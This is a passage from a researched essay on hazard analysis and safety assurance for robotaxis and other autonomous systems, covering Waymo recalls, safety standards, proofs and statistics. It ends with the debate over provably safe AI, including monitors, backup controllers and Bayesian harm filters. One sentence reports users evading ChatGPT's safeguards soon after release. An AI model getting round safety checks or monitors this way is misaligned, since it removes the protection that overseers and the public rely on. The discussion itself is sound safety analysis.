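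Narrowing the domain is a sensible first step because it needs no new driving software and works immediately, though passengers may lose service in heavy rain. It also adds to the hazard model the assumption that cars will not meet deep water on a fast road. That assumption now depends on the weather controls and the map. If a water main bursts on a dry day, neither is likely to help, and a car with the April software would still slow down and drive on. The final remedy, which Waymo was still developing when it filed, has to change that behaviour.

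### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane, rather than past a closed ramp as before. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

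NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, attributes the cars' entry into construction zones to software that failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo doesn't specify how many of the cars had each problem. The difference matters for the repair, because a car that recognised the zone would still enter it if its software ranked the zone below the other hazards.

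The ranking error resembles the two-object example. The filing doesn't name the other hazards, but if they included slow vehicles or debris, the mistake is easy to understand. A closed lane is often empty, so software that mainly counts obstacles would rate it the safest. The danger comes from workers and machines further along, which may not yet be in view.

Ranking problems also increase as the list of hazards grows. Twenty hazards can conflict in 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds another 20. Engineers can avoid ranking each pair by giving every hazard a score, but then each score has to be right relative to all the others. The utility-pole recall is an example of what can happen when a score is too low. The school-bus recall involved a similar conflict between two rules that were each reasonable alone. A longer list of hazards would not have prevented these failures and could have created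 new conflicts.

Waymo started installing the remedy on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. NHTSA's amended report of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures. The remedy therefore addressed both causes, and it added a fallback by giving remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

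### The same hazard after the remedy

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three almost certainly involved the three cars that KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame that same week.

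About a day later, police on Highway 280 in San Francisco were creating a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the May incidents.

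Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets and stressed that the Burlingame incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

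Two recalls followed around 20 November. The one for closed lanes still had no software remedy at the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software for that. According to Rivers, each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, but that is also the June figure and may have been carried over.

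It's unclear how much the June remedy helped. The June recall applied only to fifth-generation systems, while the November documents include the sixth, so some of the later incidents may have involved cars outside the June recall. Without freeway mileage, one can't tell whether the incidents became rarer. But they continued, and Waymo has now restricted freeway driving three times in eight months.

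A closed lane can take many forms. In April it was a ramp behind signs, and in May it was a lane behind cones. The traffic break had no signs or cones, only moving patrol cars. A repair that works for these recorded cases may not work for the next form. Waymo's rule to slow down whenever the car *may* be in a construction zone is more promising because the software doesn't have to identify the closure with confidence, but it still has to detect some sign that something is unusual.

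### A low crash rate and an incomplete list

Rivers also reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the comparison is roughly right, it remains a strong argument for the cars despite eight recalls.

The recalls and the crash rate mostly cover different events. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus behaviour or from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so these would not change the crash rate. In crash statistics, a car that drives through a construction zone and avoids a collision only by luck looks the same as a car that stayed out.

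An average can also hide a serious problem on one kind of road. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis have 5, spread evenly. If a tenth of that distance is on freeways, robotaxis would have half a serious crash there on average. An unlisted hazard that made serious freeway crashes ten times as common would raise the robotaxis' total from 5 to 9.5. They would still have about 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, compared with 95 percent fewer without the hazard.

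California's order is compatible with Waymo's figure because the company compares average harm over all its past driving, whereas the state judged what could happen the next time a car entered a closed lane with people in it. The average is more useful to a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive, but a road worker has more reason to care about the risk in closed lanes.

Waymo made the comparison itself, so outsiders need to check its method. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, which can distort comparisons of minor crashes but matters less for serious ones. The human benchmark should also come from similar roads, because crashes on a 25 mph city street are very different from those on a rural highway. If the human figures include many roads that the robotaxis avoid, some of the difference reflects the choice of roads. Restrictions on driving in floods or on freeways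 can also reduce the fleet's crashes without making the software any better at handling those conditions.

Deaths are even harder to compare. Waymo's software had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to the document that opened NHTSA's first school-bus investigation. At that pace, it would have reached nearly 250 million miles by the end of November 2026. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, with a 5 percent chance of none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be only modest evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. Those are also the outcomes that a hazard left out of the model could change most, for example if a car struck a whole road crew.

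### What recalls leave out

A recall filing usually gives the number of cars but not the number of miles or encounters, so it isn't enough to calculate an incident rate. If the fleet still drove 2 million miles a week in the autumn of 2026, the 11 closed-lane incidents amount to about one per million miles. The fleet had grown and probably drove more, which would lower the rate. But presumably less than half of those miles were on freeways, and far fewer passed a closed lane, so the filings don't show how likely a car is to enter a closure when it meets one.

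The incidents are also not independent. The 13 construction-zone entries that Waymo listed in June occurred on three dates, when several cars with the same software met similar conditions. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about three times the lower end if the entries are treated as 13 independent events, but about 14 times if they are treated as three encounters. Human drivers make similar mistakes, but a fault shared by thousands of cars can produce a cluster of incidents that is hard to predict from an average rate.

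Someone also has to notice the events. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and the district reported what they showed. A district without cameras might report nothing, even if robotaxis behaved the same way there. In October 2025, NHTSA had details of only one incident, in Georgia, but concluded from the miles driven that similar incidents had likely happened earlier. A robotaxi that briefly enters an empty construction zone at night may leave no witness, so the public often depends on the company's own monitoring to learn of such events.

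Some injuries do not lead to a recall because investigators find no defect or are still looking for one. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that a mandatory crash report, not a recall, prompted the investigation. The collision counts in the crash statistics whether or not a software fault caused it. The recall record and the crash record each contain events that the other lacks.

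Recalls are also a poor way to compare companies. Waymo has more cars on the road than it did in 2024, so it encounters rare situations more often and should find more problems even if its software improves. A smaller company may have no recalls because its cars have not driven far enough. Companies also differ in how closely they monitor their fleets and in when they decide that a problem is a defect. Waymo filed a recall within about two months of two low-speed contacts with a towed pickup, but took more than two years from the first known gate collision to file a recall for that problem. A rival with the same problems could have changed its software and called it a routine update, and its shorter list of recalls would make it look safer.

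## How engineers list hazards and estimate what the list leaves out

Waymo learned about its recalled faults from cars already in service. Engineers also try to find hazards before a vehicle reaches the road. They use several standards and methods, some for listing hazards and others for judging how much the list leaves out.

### Faults and insufficiencies

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers start with the vehicle's functions and ask what could happen if each one malfunctioned, for example if the brakes came on by themselves on a highway. They rate each event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that driving situation and how easily the driver could keep control. The parts involved have to meet stricter requirements when the rating is worse.

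This analysis assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended, as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448, a companion standard. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco mostly did work as intended, so a perfect search for malfunctions would have missed the main causes of both crashes.

ISO published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash, and the full standard in 2022. It covers gaps in the specification and technical limits such as a sensor's range. Either can remain harmless until a particular situation triggers it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. Another involves an omitted hazard, an uncommon road sign that a car cannot process because nobody included it in the specification.

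Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe by changing the design or restricting where the car drives, and they try to discover the unknown ones. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies this explicit treatment of unknown and unsafe scenarios as the standard's original feature. Jaywalking in Tempe was a known hazard, while the conflict that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses was probably unknown until it happened.

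Engineers can test known scenarios one by one, but for unknown ones they have to show statistically that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The ISO standard does not set the numbers. Its sample criterion is one accident per "X km", and its sample test is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers everything from cruise control to robotaxis, but two companies could follow it and accept very different risks.

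A list can also include the right hazard but describe it too coarsely. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six kinds of scenario. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. Two disturbances with the same average effect on the car's path could also differ in risk, if one mostly caused mild failures and the other mostly caused severe ones.

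### Starting from control instead of faults

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find dangerous interactions between parts that all work. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the states of the whole system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands and receive feedback.
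3. For each command, work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to give it at the wrong time or for too long.
4. Work out why that might happen.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, applies this to the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its computer was supposed to shut down the engines after touchdown, but doing so in the air is dangerous. The computer could give the command too early if it wrongly registered a landing, for example because the legs vibrated as they unfolded. Leveson and Thomas attribute the loss to this error, which they say shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements omitted them.

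Twenty-five years later, two of Amazon's drones cut power at about 200 feet for much the same reason. STPA would have led Amazon's engineers to ask what could make a drone register a landing in mid-air even if its lidar was working, but to answer that they would still have needed someone who knew how the lidar and its new software behaved.

The third step also covers the opposite mistake. In 2012, an airliner landed so softly in Moscow that the switches on its wheels did not register the touchdown. The thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the ground, therefore would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work and applied high engine power, which accelerated the plane towards an embankment.

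In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is encouraging, but Leveson developed the method, and the handbook gives few details of the comparisons. Comparing two methods also cannot reveal causes that both missed.

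In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Customers took the cars on ferries, and the device disabled the cars during the crossing. An analyst who drew control loops for the car, its driver and a thief would have left out the ferry. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly to help reviewers find gaps. Reviewers can find a command in the diagram that nobody analysed, but they are less likely to notice something missing from the diagram, such as the ferry.

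*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) combines systematic analysis with the judgement of engineers who know each function in detail, because they may notice the implicit assumptions that systematic methods often contain.

### A safety case and its indicators

UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a company to make a safety case for its product. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard provides criteria for assessing the argument but does not prescribe its form, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600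 safety standard*.

UL 4600 lists topics to consider. Its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "possibly not sufficient". Design teams have to add whatever else matters for their product.

A company can attach safety performance indicators to its safety case, which are measurements that show whether the claims and assumptions in the case still hold. Suppose Amazon had claimed that two scans a day were enough to find new obstacles near its drones' routes. A useful indicator would be how often a scan found an obstacle that had already been there while drones were flying. A single crane discovered this way at midday would have cast doubt on the claim before any drone hit one. Indicators are a good way to catch false or outdated assumptions, but engineers can only attach them to assumptions they have noticed.

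### Following distance as a formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns such assumptions into numbers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They want to prove that a car will never cause a crash. They don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it.

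For a car that follows another in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B from the start. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

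Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. Other assumptions give different results:

| Rear car's braking, b | Front car's braking, B | Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 s | 22.0 m |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 s | 27.0 m |
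| 6 | 8 | 1.0 s | 36.3 m |
| 6 | no limit | 0.5 s | 47.0 m |

If the car keeps a 22-metre gap but can actually brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the stopped car in front at about 12 metres per second, or 27 miles per hour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". Setting a very high value for B, the assumed braking limit, would cover more cases but make the car drive extremely defensively. With no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

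### Which behaviour is foreseeable?

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from a professional association of engineers, extends this approach to other situations. For each one, it lists the properties of other road users for which a developer has to set a limit, such as a front car's braking or a cyclist's sideways speed. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

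At the time, regulations contained very few such limits. IEEE cites a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using this value for B raises the distance in the example from 22 to 27 metres.

It is harder to set a limit on pedestrians' speed. The literature that IEEE reviewed includes average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crosswalks, but also a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for a person running across the road, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A car designed to allow for someone running out at that speed from behind every parked van could hardly drive through a city.

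In Tempe, the difficulty was the situation rather than the woman's speed, which was only about 1.5 metres per second. The crossings in IEEE's overview are at intersections or in or near crosswalks, and she was not close to either, though IEEE states that its selection is not exhaustive. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group behind the standard, errors of perception and prediction are out of scope, and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

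### A critique of the formula, and a reply

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the RSS formula and found a case it doesn't cover. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4, with the other values as before. The rear car travels 37.8 metres before stopping and the front car 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the front car starts slowing first, and the rear car gains almost 2 metres on it before their speeds match. If the rear car started any closer than that, it would hit the front car, even though it needs less distance to stop. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one. The paper adds a term to the formula to cover it.

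Their larger concern is that nobody knows the right values. Brakes fade when they overheat, and tyres wear down. Ice may lie under one car's wheels but not the other's, and a falling boulder can stop the front car faster than its brakes could. The safe distances they calculated at 25 metres per second ran from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on braking strength. Assuming the worst case everywhere would make the car useless on a dry summer road.

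Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving safety within each one. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. The inequality for P(harm) has the same separation, since it adds the chance that the model fails to the risk within the model. They admit that this approach "does not make uncertainty go away". In their table, a car with good brakes needs 40.5 metres on a dry road, but 695 metres if ice under its tyres reduces its braking to a twentieth of the force of gravity.

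Supporters of formal models reply that inspectors can at least audit explicit assumptions. A neural network may keep a distance that is safe only with good brakes, but nobody can easily read that assumption from its weights. With the formula, an inspector can look up the braking value b and test whether the brakes achieve it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that a controller based on RSS is safe and derives monitors that automatically check, while the car is driving, whether the proof applies.

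The reply is convincing for anything the formula contains. The critique supports it, since Koopman and his co-authors could find the missing case only because the formula was public. (Weast worked for Intel, which was Mobileye's parent company at the time and also funded the research.) But the formula, like the truck's model, has no symbol for a cyclist in the gap, so checking its values would not reveal that omission.

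### An audit of proved software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, carried out such an audit on three programs with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers, so that a service can continue if one of them crashes. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs:

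| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | a server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specifications | 2 | the specification did not prevent a request from being executed twice |
| Proof-checking tools | 3 | a tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The proved protocols | 0 | none |

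The proofs therefore worked well for what they covered. A deliberate search found no protocol bugs in the verified programs, while a sample of one year's bug reports for four similar unverified programs included 12. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified programs are larger and have many more users, but the search result is still impressive.

Some of the false assumptions were easy to find once someone looked. Chapar used published algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that could lose or repeat messages. An old message that arrived a second time could overwrite newer data.

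An omission in Verdi was harder to notice. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list all the requests the first had missed, ran out of a type of memory and crashed. The crash happened in code that a program had generated from code proved correct. The proof did not cover memory use, just as the water tank's model did not include temperature.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the boundary between proved and unproved code, which is usually only a few hundred lines. This is probably good advice for safety filters too, since they translate sensor data into model states at such a boundary. However, the researchers did not search the operating system or the hardware, so bugs there would not appear in the table. Their testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built the tools after finding those bugs, so this result doesn't measure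 how many new ones the tools would catch.

### Estimating the share of unseen hazards

The number of bugs an audit finds also doesn't show how many remain. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War, addresses part of this problem. It gives the probability that the next event will be of a type nobody has seen before:

types seen exactly once ÷ total number of events.

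Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 200 dangerous events, and 12 types of event have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6 percent. This is the share of logged events that would have been of a new type if they had come last, because only the 12 one-time events have no match among the other 199. If the fleet has a dangerous event every 50,000 miles, the company should expect a new type about once every 830,000 miles.

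With so few events, the estimate is rough. If another eight types have occurred exactly twice, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 percent.

Engineers can use the estimate to judge whether it is realistic to repair hazards as they appear. Suppose a fleet has ten hazards that each cause a dangerous event once every 100,000 miles, for a combined rate of one event every 10,000 miles. After a million miles, the fleet has logged about 100 events and has almost certainly encountered all ten hazards, so repairing them would solve the problem.

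The other fleet has 1,000 hazards that each occur once every 10 million miles. It also logs about 100 events in a million miles, but about 90 of them are the only event of their type, so the Good-Turing estimate is about 90 percent. Repairing every hazard seen so far would remove only about a tenth of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards may be unaffordable in such a case, even if all the evidence about the known hazards looks good.

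The calculation assumes that events are independent, and Amazon's drone crashes show how much this matters. Excluding the staged test with the cart and the Richardson crash, whose cause is unpublished, two drones registered a false landing, two hit a crane and two hit cables. No type occurred only once, so the estimate is zero. But the false landings had a common cause, and both crane collisions involved the same crane. If each of these pairs counts as one event, two of the resulting four events are of a type that occurred only once, and the estimate is 50 percent. Four events are far too few for a useful estimate, but shared software can cause the same distortion in data from a large fleet.

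The result also depends on what counts as a type. Fonseca's 16 bugs fall into five broad groups: communication, disk operations, resource limits, specifications and tools. Every group contains at least two bugs, so the estimate is zero. If every distinct mistake counts as its own type, the estimate is close to 100 percent. A company could make its list look more complete by using broader categories. It should choose the categories before counting, preferably so that one repair covers everything in a category.

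The method also assumes that conditions stay the same, so engineers cannot use events from city streets to estimate how many new hazards a fleet will meet on freeways. Even in familiar conditions, it estimates how often new types of event occur, not how much harm they do. The 6 percent could all be scraped bumpers, or it could include a collision with a road crew.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

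If a system has had no failures, there are no failure types to count, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the probability of failure per trial is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the true probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3.

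This rule gives the limit for Uber's 50,000 earlier runs in Tempe. It is useful only when n is reasonably large. After three successes, for example, it gives a limit of 100 percent.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that road testing alone cannot prove a self-driving car safe. They assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. A robotaxi fleet would then need to drive 3 million hours without a fatal accident, by the rule of three, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is 90 million miles at 30 miles per hour, and showing that the fleet is a thousand times safer would take 90 billion miles. The paper's minimum distances are a third as long, but a car that only just misses the safety target would have a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a fatal accident.

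"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes to prove the car's decisions safe with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and use statistics mainly for its sensors. It estimates that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing if the car has separate systems that back each other up. This estimate depends on the systems making independent errors.

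The rule of three also requires independent trials. A thousand cars that pass the same empty construction site on one night provide much less evidence than a thousand separate encounters with road workers. The conditions, including the software, also have to stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code means testing has to start again from zero.

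That is stricter than necessary for many changes. New parking software, for example, probably doesn't affect how a car follows a truck on a freeway. But to keep the evidence from miles driven before the update that led to Waymo's school-bus problem, engineers would have had to know in advance that new predictions could affect how a car waits for a bus.

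## The dispute over provable safety for advanced AI

Road testing alone can hardly prove a self-driving car safe, and some AI researchers think testing is an even weaker basis for trusting advanced AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that developers of the most capable systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof. Their critics mostly like formal proofs but doubt that anyone can prove much about the world outside a computer.

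### A shield on a larger scale

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification according to the world model. It may deliver a full proof or only an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A monitor and a backup system complete the design, and each part has a counterpart in a shield:

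| Guaranteed safe AI | Shield | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| world model | abstraction | limits on inflow and outflow |
| safety specification | logical specification | level above 0 and below 100 litres |
| verifier | synthesis program and run-time check | no opening the valve above 93 litres |
| runtime monitor | automaton that detects deviations | alarm if the level rises too fast |
| backup system | fallback action | closing the valve |

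As with a shield, the verifier can examine what the AI system proposes to do without anyone having to understand the system itself. The guarantee is again conditional. The main difference is how much the model has to cover. The water tank needed a game with 602 states, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues discuss household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. Their definition requires the world model to include every potential future effect that matters to the specification. Uber's software did not meet that standard on an ordinary road, because it left out jaywalkers.

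Engineers could not write most of these models by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank several kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low, and causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher. Specifications that hold in every possible world, and so need no model, rank highest. One system could combine several kinds, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

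### What the proposal does about a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors. One of their remedies is conservative over-approximation, in which the model allows for more behaviour than will occur. The verifier can work with a set of models instead of one, and can treat people as free to do anything within stated limits. The proof then has to hold for everything in the set, so nobody needs to predict what a particular person will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats the car in front this way, assuming only a limit on how hard that car brakes.

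This method works well for quantities with natural limits, but it can require much larger safety margins. In the earlier example, removing the limit on the front car's braking more than doubled the safe distance. People who take advice from an AI system can also respond in far more ways than a driver or a pedestrian can. The verifier may be unable to approve anything if the set includes all their possible responses, but if some are left out, the proof may not cover what someone actually does.

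The paper also gives a simple way to allow for the remaining error. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan provably meets the specification over n steps. The plan will then meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, the formula gives 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. As with the inequality for model failure, engineers still have to estimate how often the model is wrong, which is hard.

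While the AI system is running, a monitor compares observations with the world model's predictions. If they don't match, the backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The quadrotor that retreated from the fan worked in much the same way. This approach would fail for the boiling water tank, because its monitor tracks only the water level.

The backup also relies on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that simply switching off a moving car's controller would be unsafe. In their self-driving example, the backup follows a smaller specification and assumes less about its surroundings than the main system. Whether it assumes less is a useful test for any fallback action. Pulling over in San Francisco failed this test because the car needed to know what was around and beneath it just after its tracking had broken down. For an AI system that balances a power grid, the backup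 might be the human operators, who could be as unready as the operator in Tempe if they rarely had to act.

### Many weighted hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a different remedy in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They bound the probability of harm over many hypotheses about the world, each weighted by the evidence for it. The bound holds only if the true hypothesis is among them.

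A small constructed example shows how such a bound can work. An AI system proposes an action, and a safety filter has three hypotheses about what will happen:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 1 percent. A filter that accepts an average risk of up to 2 percent would permit the action, even though harm is very likely if C is true. A more cautious filter uses the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis with a weight above some cutoff, such as 0.1 percent. Here that is 90 percent, so the filter blocks the action. If the true hypothesis is on the list and above the cutoff, the real risk cannot exceed the filter's figure.

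Misleading evidence could push the true hypothesis below the cutoff, but this is unlikely. Let w be its weight, p(x) the probability it gives to an observation x, and m(x) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to x. When x occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/w by m(x)/p(x). Since x really does occur with probability p(x), the average factor is

Σ p(x) · m(x)/p(x) = Σ m(x) ≤ 1,

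where the sums run over the observations that can occur. So 1/w does not grow on average. A standard inequality then shows that it has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. A true hypothesis that starts with a weight of 10 percent therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 0.1 percent. The observations do not have to be independent, which is an advantage over the rule of three.

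None of this helps if the true hypothesis is missing. Fulton and Platzer's method of discarding contradicted models has the same limitation, but it can run out of candidates, which engineers could treat as an alarm. Weights always add up to 100 percent, so if every hypothesis is wrong, they usually shift towards the one that fits the data best, and the filter can end up giving it nearly all the weight. The filter therefore needs a separate check on whether its best hypothesis predicts well. Even that check can miss a hazard that none of the hypotheses cover. In the water tank, a thousand hypotheses about flow rates might all predict the level correctly while the water boils.

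A broader list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one. Exact calculation over such a list is usually infeasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe neural networks that could sample hypotheses, including causal models, in proportion to their weight. Sampling is least reliable for the unlikely hypotheses that a cautious filter depends on. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent samples. A very broad list also gives the true hypothesis a very small starting weight, so the cutoff has to be even lower to keep it. That lets in more far-fetched hypotheses, some of which will predict disaster from almost any action.

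### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's critics, starts from the fact that a proof is about symbols. His objections reached many readers through Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors that quotes them at length. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. A proof about a physical system applies only to a simplified and uncertain representation of it.
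2. A precise prediction requires complete rules and detailed data about the system's starting condition. Nobody has both for a human body or mind.
3. The most serious threats from AI involve bodies and minds, so strong guarantees against them are out of reach.
4. AI can help to prove theorems, but modelling and specification are harder. An AI system good enough to do those would arrive too late to help.

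Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no comparable guarantee about the landing. The Mars Polar Lander is an even stronger example. Its software requirements omitted false touchdown signals, so a proof that the software met those requirements would not have saved the spacecraft.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model used only to predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model also needs less data about the starting condition, because a range is often enough. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but a rough substitute with three extra springs was good enough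 for the robot to beat most human players. She acknowledges that this model has no certified limit on its error, and suggests adding a monitor and a backup controller for when it is wrong.

The hardware experiments support Ammann's case against requiring complete models. Alan and colleagues used a single bound to cover their truck's unmodelled braking lag, and a single term in the quadrotor's model accounted for the fan's effect. One term was enough because a quadrotor can hit the floor only by moving downwards, and every cause of that movement affects its vertical acceleration.

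A model can leave out most causes of harm if they all have to act through a variable that it includes and bounds. Dickson's argument is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it applies wherever engineers can't find such a variable.

He also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes a particular machine and not a slightly different one. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and hardware that resists tampering. These could have shown whether Amazon's drones were running the approved software, but not whether that software would recognise the ground.

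### When is a DNA sequence safe?

Both sides use DNA synthesis machines as a test case, because someone might use one to make a dangerous virus. According to Ammann, Dickson's essay holds that nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without a molecular simulation of a whole human body. Ammann proposes a narrower check, in which a program would model how each protein encoded by the virus's genes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect a person.

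Cell entry is a good choice of variable because infection requires it. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, as Ammann accepts, which is needless blocking. But it covers only infection. A sequence might encode a toxin, or belong to a virus that destroys crops, and do great harm without entering a human cell. If the specification were meant to prevent harm in general, these would be omitted hazards.

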